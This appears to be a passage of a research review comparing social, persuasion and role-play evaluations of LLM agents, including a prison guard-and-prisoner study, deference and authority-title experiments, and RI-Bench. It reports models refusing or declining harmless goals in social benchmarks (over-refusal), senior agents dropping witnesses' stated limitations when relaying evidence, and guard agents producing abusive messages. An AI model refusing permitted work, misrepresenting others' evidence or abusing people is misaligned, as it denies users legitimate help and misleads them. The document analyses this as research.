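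However, the experiment can't separate the effect of changing the guard's personality from that of changing the prisoner's, because blank guards only met blank prisoners. Adding 10 points to both guard effects and taking 10 from both prisoner effects would fit the data equally well. The abusive guard's effect would then be 35 points, and a peaceful prisoner would seem to reduce toxicity. Campedelli and colleagues suggest that a very submissive prisoner may fuel the guard's abuse, but this regression gives little support for that.

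Adding the guard's effect to the prisoner's avoids the problem, because the sums are the same however the effects are split:

| Guard | Prisoner | Toxic messages compared with the blank pair |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | Rebellious | +36 points |
| Abusive | Peaceful | +28 points |
| Respectful | Rebellious | −2 points |
| Respectful | Peaceful | −10 points |

With the same kind of prisoner, the share of toxic messages was about 38 points higher in conversations with abusive guards than in those with respectful guards. This difference is well supported, but the guards were prompted to behave this way.

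The blank pairs are more interesting because some of their messages were toxic even though nobody told them to be hostile. The share of toxic messages must have been at least about 10%, because it was 10 percentage points higher than for respectful guards with peaceful prisoners. Campedelli and colleagues conclude that assigning the roles is enough to produce antisocial behavior.

However, a blank guard is still instructed to keep control and prevent insubordination, which gives it a reason to be stern. The study also has no comparison with equals, such as two neighbors arguing over a fence, so it's hard to tell how much of the hostility comes from rank and how much would arise in any conflict between two characters.

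The prisoner's goal had almost no effect on abuse. Changing the goal from escape to yard time reduced toxic messages by only 1.6 points, even though it made persuasion much easier. Guards apparently were no more hostile to prisoners who wanted to escape, perhaps because so few of them asked to.

Abuse usually stayed level or peaked early and then declined. Campedelli and colleagues also tested whether one agent's toxicity predicted the other's in the next message, and found no sign that the agents were provoking each other. The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Each agent sends only nine or ten messages in a conversation, so the tests could detect only a strong pattern. Even so, they were significant in up to 25% of conversations in some settings, while chance alone would produce about 5%.

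### A famous and disputed original

Zimbardo saw the Stanford experiment as evidence that ordinary people can become cruel when a situation gives them power. The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam, who ran their own prison study with the BBC, argue instead that people don't take on such roles automatically, and that the Stanford experimenters encouraged the guards to act as they did. If they are right, the Stanford experiment doesn't show that a role alone produces abuse, and a similar result from language models wouldn't confirm a known human tendency.

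Campedelli told FBK that the aim was never to replicate Zimbardo's experiment or to measure how humanlike models are. Still, the Stanford experiment is so well known that the models' training data almost certainly included accounts of it. Naming the experiment in the prompt made little difference, but a model may associate a guard and a prisoner with cruelty even without the name, since its training data also includes many prison novels and film scripts. A guard with no assigned personality that insults a prisoner could be reproducing a stock character, and the same model might behave quite differently as a head nurse or a shift manager.

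The insult matters to someone deploying such a model whatever its source, but the source affects how far the finding applies to other hierarchies. FBK writes that the team plans to study agents that protect sensitive data from other agents, and police agents that deal with civilians. It would also be useful to study a calmer setting, such as a quiet office.

The choice of models also limits the study. The three that stayed in the original analysis have only 7, 8 and 35 billion parameters, and the researchers ran them in compressed form, so they are far weaker than current flagship models. Adding GPT-4.1 helps, though the estimated effects of the guard's personality on toxicity stayed at 25 and 12 points.

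### Who gives way

Rank can also affect agents that have no reason to fight. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a Columbia University master's thesis, adapts a 1972 experiment in which people revised their judgments after hearing from a partner of higher or lower rank. Here, two agents rate the same movie review from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), see each other's rating and may then change their own. An agent counts as deferring if its rating moves more than 0.01 toward its partner's.

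Barkett used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, either with a copy of itself or with the older and weaker GPT-3.5. Each row covers about 500 reviews:

| Agents | Rank | First agent defers, % | Second agent defers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano and a copy | equal | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and a copy | first is senior | 24.1 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5 | not mentioned | 75.8 | 75.4 |
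| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5 | equal | 75.7 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5 | first is senior | 37.1 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5 | second is senior | 77.1 | 74.1 |

Between two copies of the same model, rank made the senior agent firmer and the junior one more compliant. Between different models, the only large effect was on GPT-4.1-nano, whose deference fell from 76% to 37% when it was the senior agent. GPT-3.5 deferred about as often whatever its rank.

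Barkett concludes that differences in capability matter more than rank, and that the models have some implicit sense of which of them is more capable. If they did, GPT-4.1-nano, as the more capable model, should have deferred less than GPT-3.5 when their ranks were equal, but the table shows that the two deferred almost equally often. A simpler explanation is that the description of its rank may just have had little effect on GPT-3.5.

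The higher deference between different models could also arise without the models sensing each other's capability. Two copies of one model will often give a review the same rating, so neither can move toward the other, and Barkett's definition counts this as not deferring. Different models disagree more often, so they have more chances to defer. Counting only the trials where the first ratings differed would show how much of the gap in deference remains.

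The prompt's wording strongly affected deference. In a pilot, Barkett described only the agents' credentials and expertise, and the junior agent deferred just 6 points more than the senior one, a difference that could be chance. The gap grew to 35 points when the prompt named a team leader and a trainee and stated whose judgment should take precedence, so a junior agent that deferred was largely following an instruction. People in the 1972 experiment needed less encouragement, since they deferred to a military officer on a visual task that had nothing to do with rank.

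### Titles that make an agent stubborn

A title on its own can still have an effect. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two agents discuss which of two pieces of writing was better. One agent was called "General Public". The other had one of nine titles, which the researchers sorted into three kinds of authority: formal position (Judge, Foreman, Management), personal respect (Supervisor, Leader, Mentor) and expertise (Specialist, Expert, Attorney).

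They measured how often the ordinary agent's choice matched the titled agent's first judgment, before and after hearing from it. These are the average increases in agreement by the fourth of twelve turns, in percentage points, worked out from the published results for each title:

| Authority | GPT-4o, FairEval | GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | DeepSeek R1, FairEval | DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
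| Formal position | 1.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Personal respect | 8.4 | 18.3 | 11.7 | 9.4 |
| Expertise | 7.9 | 14.4 | 10.4 | 8.3 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that respect and expertise sway agents more than formal position does. GPT-4o's results support this on both sets of texts, but DeepSeek R1 shows only small differences, and formal position sways it slightly more on Topical-Chat. DeepSeek R1 often reached 95% to 100% agreement, which left little room for differences. The study's classification of authority is also debatable, since most people would say that a supervisor's authority comes from a formal position.

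Their second experiment is more informative. They took conversations between two General Public agents and changed only the second agent's title, leaving the discussion the same. With GPT-4o on FairEval, most titles made the second agent less likely to agree with the first agent's opening argument. Its judgment matched the first agent's opening choice 91% of the time when neither had a title, but only 54% to 74% of the time when it had one of these titles.

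The titled agent's influence in these conversations therefore seems to come partly from holding its position. The ordinary agent changes its position fairly easily, so the two end up closer to the titled agent's view. This fits GPT-4.1-nano's behavior as a senior partner. The evidence is again weaker for DeepSeek R1, which showed a smaller drop in agreement on FairEval and no consistent drop on Topical-Chat.

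A titled agent also has to favor one text to influence the ordinary agent. As the titled agent, GPT-4o gave both texts the same score in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the title and the texts, and the ordinary agent didn't become neutral in response. There was no agreed right choice between the texts, so the study can't show whether following the titled agent made the final choice better or worse.

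### The power to order a rewrite

In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of five agents write business reports on 43 gaming laptops. In each team, a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a critic worked under a manager. The manager could send work back to be redone at most twice in the hierarchical version, but could only comment in the flat version. For each laptop, both teams used the same models in the same roles.

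Five model judges scored the flat teams slightly higher. The flat teams averaged 4.72 out of 5 on usefulness and the hierarchical teams 4.62, with a similarly small gap in clarity. The hierarchical teams also used 51.5% more tokens. The extra tokens went into coordination and rewriting, since the finished reports were about the same length.

Reports from the hierarchical teams had 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", than those from the flat teams. Their first drafts hedged about as much as the flat teams' reports, and the difference appeared after the manager demanded a revision. Writers typically kept most of the earlier draft but softened its claims and added qualifications, a bit like an employee who can't tell what the boss dislikes.

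Agachan and colleagues suggest that a manager should order rewrites only when it can verify a specific fault. The advice is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show that authority helps in such cases. Nearly all the reports had the laptops' specifications right under both versions, so a manager had almost nothing to correct.

It's also unclear whether the manager's authority or the rewriting itself caused the hedging. No team had a colleague of equal rank who could ask for a second draft, and such a request might have had the same effect. Hedging isn't always a fault either, since some of the original claims may have been too confident.

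People didn't clearly share the judges' preference. Two raters compared the reports on 20 of the laptops without knowing which team wrote them. Leaving out ties, they preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 choices. One rater mostly favored the flat teams and the other the hierarchical ones.

### What senior agents do with other agents' work

A senior agent can also fail the agents below it by handling their work carelessly. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested this with more recent models. Their benchmark, RI-Bench, measures role integrity, which is whether an agent still carries out the duties of its role when it uses material from its subordinates. It covers three duties:

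- Weighing arguments. The chairs of a scientific conference decide whether to accept a paper after reading four reviews. Three vague reviews argue against the paper's real outcome, and one detailed review argues for it.
- Verifying facts. A judge writes a ruling after lawyers for both sides have spoken. One side's argument contains a false statement about the history of the case, which the judge can check against the record.
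- Relaying evidence. The chair of a parliamentary committee reports claims from witnesses, each of whom attached two limitations, such as a small sample.

The senior agents repeated false facts in only 2.9% of rulings, but did much worse at their other two duties. The table shows how often each model sided with the three vague reviews and how often it cited a witness's claim without either limitation. "Reminded" means the prompt listed the role's duties.

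| Model | Sided with vague reviews, % | Reminded, % | Dropped both limitations, % | Reminded, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51 | 25 | 34 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47 | 30 | 44 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50 | 36 | 45 | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | 71 | 33 | 57 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43 | 23 | 65 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 66 | 27 | 60 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38 | 29 | 48 | 29 |
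| All eight | 48 | 28 | 47 | 33 |

A chair may side with the vague reviews because it read the paper and agrees with them, which isn't a failure. To check for this, Xie and colleagues gave the models the paper without any reviews. The models still decided against the real outcome 31% of the time, so the reviews account for about 17 of the 48 points. They account for 47 points for GLM-5.3 and none for Claude Opus 5. Removing the numerical scores from the reviews barely changed the results, so the chairs were responding to the reviews' arguments.

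The reminders helped most models, but they may also have made the chairs more inclined to disagree with the majority. When the three agreeing reviews were detailed and supported the real outcome, the chairs followed them 99% of the time without the reminder and 91% with it. A chair that simply distrusts majorities would score higher on the main test without weighing arguments any better.

The figures for dropped limitations are useful mainly for comparing models. Three people labeled a sample of the reports, and their individual estimates of how often a cited claim had lost its limitations ranged from 14% to 85%. Their majority labels put the rate at 47%, the same as the model judge's estimate.

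General capability explains only part of the differences. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on an independent capability index but last on the average of the three duties. The rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.5 across all eight. This estimate is rough because there are so few models, but it is lower than the 0.79 correlation between SocialGym's ratings and a test of general knowledge.

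Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison without a hierarchy. A model with no rank might drop just as many limitations when it summarizes the same testimony, in which case the problem would be careless summarizing and have little to do with authority. The "subordinates" were also written documents, which couldn't object or ask for a correction.

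## Where the three kinds of evaluation agree and where they conflict

Results from social intelligence benchmarks, persuasion tests and role-play tests sometimes seem to contradict each other. Changing the characters makes little difference in AgentSense but a very large difference in the prison study. A small Mistral model does well in AgentSense, while a closely related model breaks character in most of its prison conversations. Some of these conflicts may arise because the tests' rules differ in almost every respect that could affect a score.

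| Evaluation | Counterpart | What counts as success | Refusal | Do profiles vary? | Who scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA, Zhou and colleagues | another agent or a person | seven scores, averaged | no separate category; an agent may leave | yes, five pairs of characters per scenario | a model judge, checked against people |
| AgentSense, Mou and colleagues | one to four other agents | yes or no for each goal, plus a quiz on private facts | no separate category | yes, five casts per scene | the agents, three model judges and an answer key |
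| Nine persuasion methods, Dementaviciute and colleagues | the same persuadee model in seven of the nine | varies: changed opinions, games won, money given, ratings | counts as zero, or left out in a second analysis | in Reduce Meat, two personas | the persuadee, fixed rules, a model judge or a trained scorer |
| PERSO, Zamani and colleagues | none; the model reads forum threads | picking the reply that won, forecasting the poster's reaction | not relevant | real posters | the poster's award and an answer key |
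| Prison study, Campedelli and colleagues | a copy of the same model | the guard agrees, even conditionally | a prisoner who never asks counts as "not tried" | yes, three personalities per role | two human readers, with a third for disagreements |
| PersonaGym, Samuel and colleagues | none; set questions | fidelity to the persona, from 1 to 5 | lowers the score | yes, 200 personas | two model judges |
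| SocialArena, Wang and colleagues | none; the model writes one turn | people prefer the reply | no separate label | characters differ by scenario | at least three people per pair of replies |

*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) discusses the prison study together with research on negotiation and cooperation. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, groups it with SOTOPIA as research that assigns roles to study social behavior. Van Duijn and colleagues say both show a similar weakness in models, which can judge a situation sensibly and still behave badly in it. SOTOPIA gives this some support, since Llama-2 did well on static tests and poorly in conversation. The prison study can't support it in the same way, because Campedelli and colleagues never asked the models to judge the guard's conduct.

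Zamani and colleagues also compare benchmarks in a table, where they class AgentSense as a test of behavior only. This leaves out AgentSense's questions about private facts, which they mention elsewhere in the paper.

### Failing at a goal and never trying

In AgentSense, models do worst at competition and conflict resolution. In the prison study, they do worst by far at getting the guard to help them escape. Both results fit the idea that agents struggle when another character's goal conflicts with their own, but the two studies record different kinds of failure.

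AgentSense measures only whether a character achieved its goal. An agent that argued for its goal throughout the conversation and failed gets the same result as one that never raised it. The readers in the prison study labeled these cases separately. The published percentages imply that prisoners failed to win an escape in 474 valid conversations, and that in 355 of these (75%) the prisoner never asked for one. The share was 51% for Orca 2, 72% for Command R and 94% for Llama 3.

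Under AgentSense's rule, the success rate for escapes would be about 5%. Most of the failures happened before any persuasion began, because the prisoner never asked, though most people would read the rate as a failure of persuasion. Among the prisoners who did ask, about 17% succeeded, which is still low.

Nobody has made the same split for AgentSense, so it's unclear how many of its failures are also cases of not trying. Some are, such as the FBI agent who wanted advice on an investigation but made small talk instead. Others probably aren't, because models overrated their progress most on conflict goals, and an agent that thinks it has settled a quarrel has presumably tried to settle it.

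SocialEval provides better evidence that conflict itself is difficult. Its models had to choose from ready-made lines, so they couldn't fail by staying silent, but they still did worst where the characters' interests clashed. They often chose a friendlier line over one that would have worked.

The goals also differ by design. No goal in AgentSense is supposed to depend on another character's goal, whereas in the prison the guard's instruction to keep control directly rules out an escape. So although the two studies agree on the general direction, the prison result isn't simply a more extreme version of the AgentSense one.

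### Whose profile changes the outcome

In AgentSense, Mou and colleagues found no significant difference between casts in over 92% of their scene templates. In the prison study, by contrast, changing the guard's personality had one of the largest effects. This may be because AgentSense varies biographies, such as a character's age, job and values, while the prison study instructs the character with power to be hostile.

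The prison study allows a partial test of this, because it also varied the personality of the character without power. Dividing one published odds ratio by another shows the effect of changing one personality while the other stays the same:

| Change | Other character | Odds of persuasion multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Guard from abusive to respectful | peaceful prisoner | 13.0 |
| Guard from abusive to respectful | rebellious prisoner | 8.5 |
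| Prisoner from rebellious to peaceful | respectful guard | 1.7 |
| Prisoner from rebellious to peaceful | abusive guard | 1.1 |

The guard's personality mattered far more than the prisoner's, which supports the part of the explanation about power. But the instructions weren't equally strong. An abusive guard is told to be merciless unconditionally, while a rebellious prisoner is told to rebel only if the guard seems to ignore its needs. A fully defiant prisoner might have had a larger effect.

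Conversations with a respectful guard also had higher odds of success than those between two blank characters, so the effect isn't limited to hostility. The hostile and respectful instructions both tell the guard how to treat the person making the request. A new job or age in AgentSense usually doesn't do that, and the procedure already chose characters to suit the scene.

Formal authority may not be necessary either. In Reduce Meat, one of the persuasion tests, the persuadee has no rank over the persuader but decides whether the attempt succeeds. Replacing an easily persuaded character with a stubborn one partly reversed the ranking of the models. This result concerns rankings, not success rates, so it isn't directly comparable to the prison result, but it suggests that profiles matter most when they describe how the deciding character will respond.

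The scoring also hides some of these effects. The prison study counts only the prisoner's goal, but the main AgentSense results cover every character in a scene. If an AgentSense judge scored an escape attempt, either the prisoner would succeed and the guard would fail to keep control, or the reverse, so the average would be 50% whether the guard was cruel or kind.

The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. AgentSense's test was also too weak to rule out sizable effects of profiles.

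### What a weak partner does to the score

The partner affects scores in all three kinds of evaluation, but not always in the same direction. According to van Duijn and colleagues, SOTOPIA found that weaker agents weaken their partners, and Mou and colleagues saw the same in AgentSense. This makes sense when two characters need each other's help. In persuasion, however, a partner that gives in easily makes the persuader look better. This now happens in SOTOPIA's hard scenes too, where GPT-5.5 scores higher with small models as partners than with a copy of itself.

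An absolute score is therefore hard to interpret unless the partner is known, but the ranking of models seems more stable. Persuasion rankings stayed fairly similar when the persuadee model changed, although each check used only 20 items. SocialGym's ratings barely depended on the opponents. The exception is Reduce Meat, where the persuadee's character changed but the model stayed the same.

Role-play tests provide much less evidence about the effect of partners. PersonaGym has no partners, and PersonaArena uses one fixed model for all the other characters. The prison study suggests that a partner can affect whether an agent keeps its role. In one published Mixtral conversation, both agents wrote only their own character's dialogue for the first two turns. The guard then added some of the prisoner's lines to its message, and the prisoner's reply included lines for the guard. By its fourth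 turn, the guard was starting its message as the prisoner.

The second agent may have copied behavior from the conversation history, or it could have drifted from its role on its own, since it was the same model. Pairing Mixtral with a model that reliably keeps its role would show which is more likely, but Campedelli and colleagues always used two copies of the same model.

### How a Mistral model can score 82 and still lose its role

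Mistral 7B achieved 82% of its goals in AgentSense, which put it level with GPT-3.5. In the prison study, a Mistral 7B model produced unusable conversations 90.5% of the time. The two results come from different versions of the model and very different rules:

| | AgentSense | Prison study |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Instruct v0.3 | Instruct v0.2, compressed |
| Longest message | 128 tokens | no limit listed |
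| Messages per conversation | up to 15 | 19 |
| Temperature | 1 | 0.7 |
| Effect of writing the other character's lines | none, unless the judges decide that a goal was missed | the whole conversation is invalid |

The last row probably matters most. In the prison study, one agent speaking for the other is enough to fail both of them. If each message had the same independent chance p of containing such a break, the share of failed conversations would be

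failed = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁹.

If breaks were independent, a model that broke role in only about 12% of its messages would still fail 90.5% of conversations. At the same rate, 84% of AgentSense's 15-message conversations would contain a break, and the goal scores might barely change as a result. The 12% is only an illustration, because breaks probably aren't independent. An agent that has started writing a script tends to continue it.

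The limit on message length could also have helped in AgentSense, where the prompt likewise asked for a single paragraph. But it wouldn't have prevented every break, because in the published Mistral conversation the prisoner starts talking 44 words into the guard's first message, well before a 128-token limit would have cut the message off.

Mistral failed 181 of 200 conversations with each of the prisoner's goals, so the goal doesn't explain the failures. The change from v0.2 to v0.3 might explain some of them, but nobody has run both versions under the same rules.

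Version 0.2 was also used with the nine persuasion methods. Dementaviciute and colleagues had rules for refusals, empty replies and unreadable output, but these don't cover a persuader that writes the persuadee's lines. A persuasion score, like a goal score, can therefore fail to reflect role drift at all. The 82% means that judges thought the characters usually got what they wanted, and it shouldn't count as evidence that Mistral can stay in role.

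### Could unwillingness lower social scores too?

Refusals clearly lower some persuasion scores, especially on manipulative tasks. They could also lower scores on social benchmarks, where they would be harder to notice.

The SOTOPIA prompt in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) lets an agent leave if it has achieved its goals, if it loses patience or if "this conversation makes you uncomfortable". If an agent leaves because it is uncomfortable, the judge still scores its goal in the usual way, so the result looks the same as if the agent had stayed and been outmaneuvered.

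Mou and colleagues suspected that safety training affected some AgentSense scenes in which a character's goal goes against common values, such as having an emotional outburst. A model that won't let its character get angry fails that goal, however well it understands the scene. The prisoners who never asked to escape may be another case, although they could also have judged the request hopeless.

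Even rare refusals could change a close ranking. In AgentSense, GPT-4o led Qwen2.5-14b by 88.36% to 88.14%, and it would lose that lead if it refused about one in 400 of the goals it would otherwise have achieved. Refusals would have to be far more common to erase the larger gaps further down the table.

Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests with benchmarks that test whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Models that did better on the first kind tended to do worse on the second. A model that is good at refusing real manipulation might therefore also decline some harmless goals, such as having a character bluff about a price.

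Unwillingness may lower scores on social benchmarks, but this is still a guess because neither SOTOPIA nor AgentSense counts refusals separately. Most of their goals are also ordinary, such as getting to know someone, and models have no reason to decline them. If unwillingness does lower scores, the effect is probably concentrated in scenes with conflict or deceit. Models also do worst in those scenes, so it is difficult to tell whether the low scores reflect inability or unwillingness.

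### Tests of one concept that disagree

These problems don't show that social and persuasive abilities are unusually hard to measure, because Desai and colleagues found similar problems with many ordinary benchmarks. They grouped benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked 53 models alike.

Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often didn't agree. Correlations among bias benchmarks and among refusal benchmarks varied widely and were frequently near or below zero. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks agreed much better, but a knowledge benchmark agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as with other knowledge benchmarks, so these tests may all be measuring one general ability. The persuasion methods have both problems, since they agree only weakly overall and capability accounts for some of that agreement.

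A benchmark can also measure something other than what its name suggests. One question in BBQ, a bias test, describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might pick the man, but so might a model that just reasons badly. The 53 models' rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. AgentSense's questions about private facts have a similar weakness, because a model can often guess the answer before the conversation starts.

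Ideally, researchers would measure every concept with every method, as Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959, to find out whether a disagreement comes from the concept or the method. The evaluations in the first table are far from this design. The prison study relies on human readers, AgentSense mainly on model judges, and PERSO on an award from a forum user. When two of them disagree, a difference in scoring is as plausible an explanation as a difference in the ability being measured.

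The estimated effect of scoring depends partly on how Desai and colleagues classified it. When they distinguished only between tests scored by a model judge and all other tests, only a shared judge predicted similar rankings. When they also separated multiple-choice tests from free answers with an exact key, a shared concept predicted similar rankings too, with a coefficient of 0.14, compared with 0.28 for a shared format. The concept therefore has some influence, but it seems weaker than that of the format.

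Their comparison of single-turn tests didn't control for general ability. They also point out that low agreement between tests doesn't prove the tests are bad, since a concept such as bias may have several parts that aren't correlated. The same could be true of persuasion, since getting a donation and changing someone's mind about a policy may be different skills.

### No model has taken all three kinds of test

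No published study appears to have run the same set of models through an interactive social benchmark, a persuasion test and a role-play test. The existing results can't easily fill the gap. AgentSense has eleven models, the persuasion comparison fifteen and the prison study five in its original version. Each pair of these studies has exactly one model in common, and no model appears in all three:

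- AgentSense and the persuasion comparison share Qwen2.5-7B.
- AgentSense and the prison study share Llama 3 8B.
- The persuasion comparison and the prison study share Mistral 7B v0.2.

A rank correlation between any two of them is therefore impossible to calculate.

Some studies cover two of the three kinds of evaluation. Sun and colleagues used both CoSER and SOTOPIA, but their results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-nano show only that the two tests can disagree, not how often. NICE includes written questions on influencing people and keeping a stable role, but no conversations.

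SocialArena comes closest to a common test, since people judged the same 15 models on role-play, reasoning about mental states and choosing what to do. It doesn't score persuasion separately. Comments on role-play were split fairly evenly between praise and criticism, while those on the other two abilities were mostly critical. Wang and colleagues conclude that models seem socially capable because they keep up a consistent style, and that role-play tests may overestimate them. PersonaGym's high scores would be consistent with that. But the number of critical comments also depends on what annotators find worth mentioning, so it doesn't precisely measure how much weaker one ability is than another.

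Wang and colleagues also suggest that social intelligence is largely independent of problem-solving, because models such as GLM-5 do well on technical benchmarks but lag behind similar models in SocialArena. That conflicts with results from SocialGym, whose ratings correlate closely with scores on a test of general knowledge, and from most of the persuasion methods, which give more capable models higher scores. These correlations are stronger evidence than a few examples, and SocialArena also ranks small models lowest. Social skill probably does depend on general ability, though individual models can do noticeably better or worse than that ability would predict.

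The evidence for people is even weaker. The three students who took PERSO also filled out a questionnaire about their own social abilities. They ranked in the same order on choosing the winning reply as on self-reported social skills, but with three people, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

The relationship between the characters also affected the rankings in SocialArena. Wang and colleagues ranked the models separately for scenes between friends, family members, strangers, and superiors and subordinates, among others. The ranking within one type of scene was stable when they split the data in half, but it was often quite different from the ranking in another type, even though the tasks and the human judging were the same. A model's rank in AgentSense, where most scenes take place among friends and family, may therefore poorly predict how it would rank as a prison guard,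 even if both studies used identical rules.
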